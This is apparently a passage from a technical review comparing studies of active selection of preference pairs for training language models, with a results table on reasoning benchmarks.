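The studies differ in what the program chooses. Gleave and Irving, Melo and colleagues, and Zhao and Jun let it choose among existing comparisons, so it can request too many labels for similar prompts, a fault that Melo and colleagues had to correct. Asghari and colleagues gave every prompt exactly one label and let the program choose only which replies to compare, so it could not repeat prompts. It also had many pairs to choose from, because 16 replies make 120 possible pairs. A fixed dataset may contain only one pair for a prompt, and its two replies may mean the same thing.

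Random selection also works better with new replies. In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, random pairs from the current policy were much more useful than random pairs from the starting model. That fits the explanation in Oh and colleagues, who found no further gain from choosing pairs by uncertainty. Other differences between the two studies could also explain their different results. Asghari and colleagues chose pairs by ensemble disagreement and kept a separate reward model. They also tried updating the policy without a reward model and found the results uncompetitive, so the online DPO experiments may have lacked something that selection by uncertainty needs to work.

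The studies also measured success differently. Melo and colleagues and Cercola and colleagues measured how well the reward model predicts preferences, while Asghari and colleagues and Oh and colleagues measured the policy. The two don't always improve together. In the merging-traffic control task, every active rule gave a more accurate reward model than random selection but a worse policy. However, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents a system for choosing reply pairs to label, reports that its two recommended rules gave both stronger reward models and stronger fine-tuned models than fixed heuristics did.

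The starting model also matters. In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on reasoning problems, using four rounds of 300 labels from GPT-5, which could see the correct answers. One of their baselines was a rule that combines the entropy of the replies with low confidence about which reply is better. They credit this rule to Muldrew and colleagues (2024). Oh and colleagues cite the same work for their own rule, but theirs prefers large reward differences.

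| Model and test | Before training | Random | Entropy and low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 23.5% | 34.6% | 39.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B, GSM8K | 88.4% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 4.6% | 12.1% | 13.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B, MATH | 69.2% | 70.9% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, WebInstruct | 7.7% | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B, WebInstruct | 35.9% | 44.1% | 52.5% |

On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, selection added 4.8 points for the weaker model and 1.0 for the stronger one, which had few mistakes left to correct. The paper concludes that selection matters more when the starting model has substantial room to improve. On the physics problems of WebInstruct, however, the stronger model gained more, 8.4 points against 5.3, so room to improve on the task seems to matter more than the model's general strength. In the experiments with GPT-5 judges on general instructions, random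 selection raised the win rate only to between 53% and 58%, which left little for a better rule to add. The reasoning problems also have correct answers, so label noise is less likely to mislead a rule based on low confidence.
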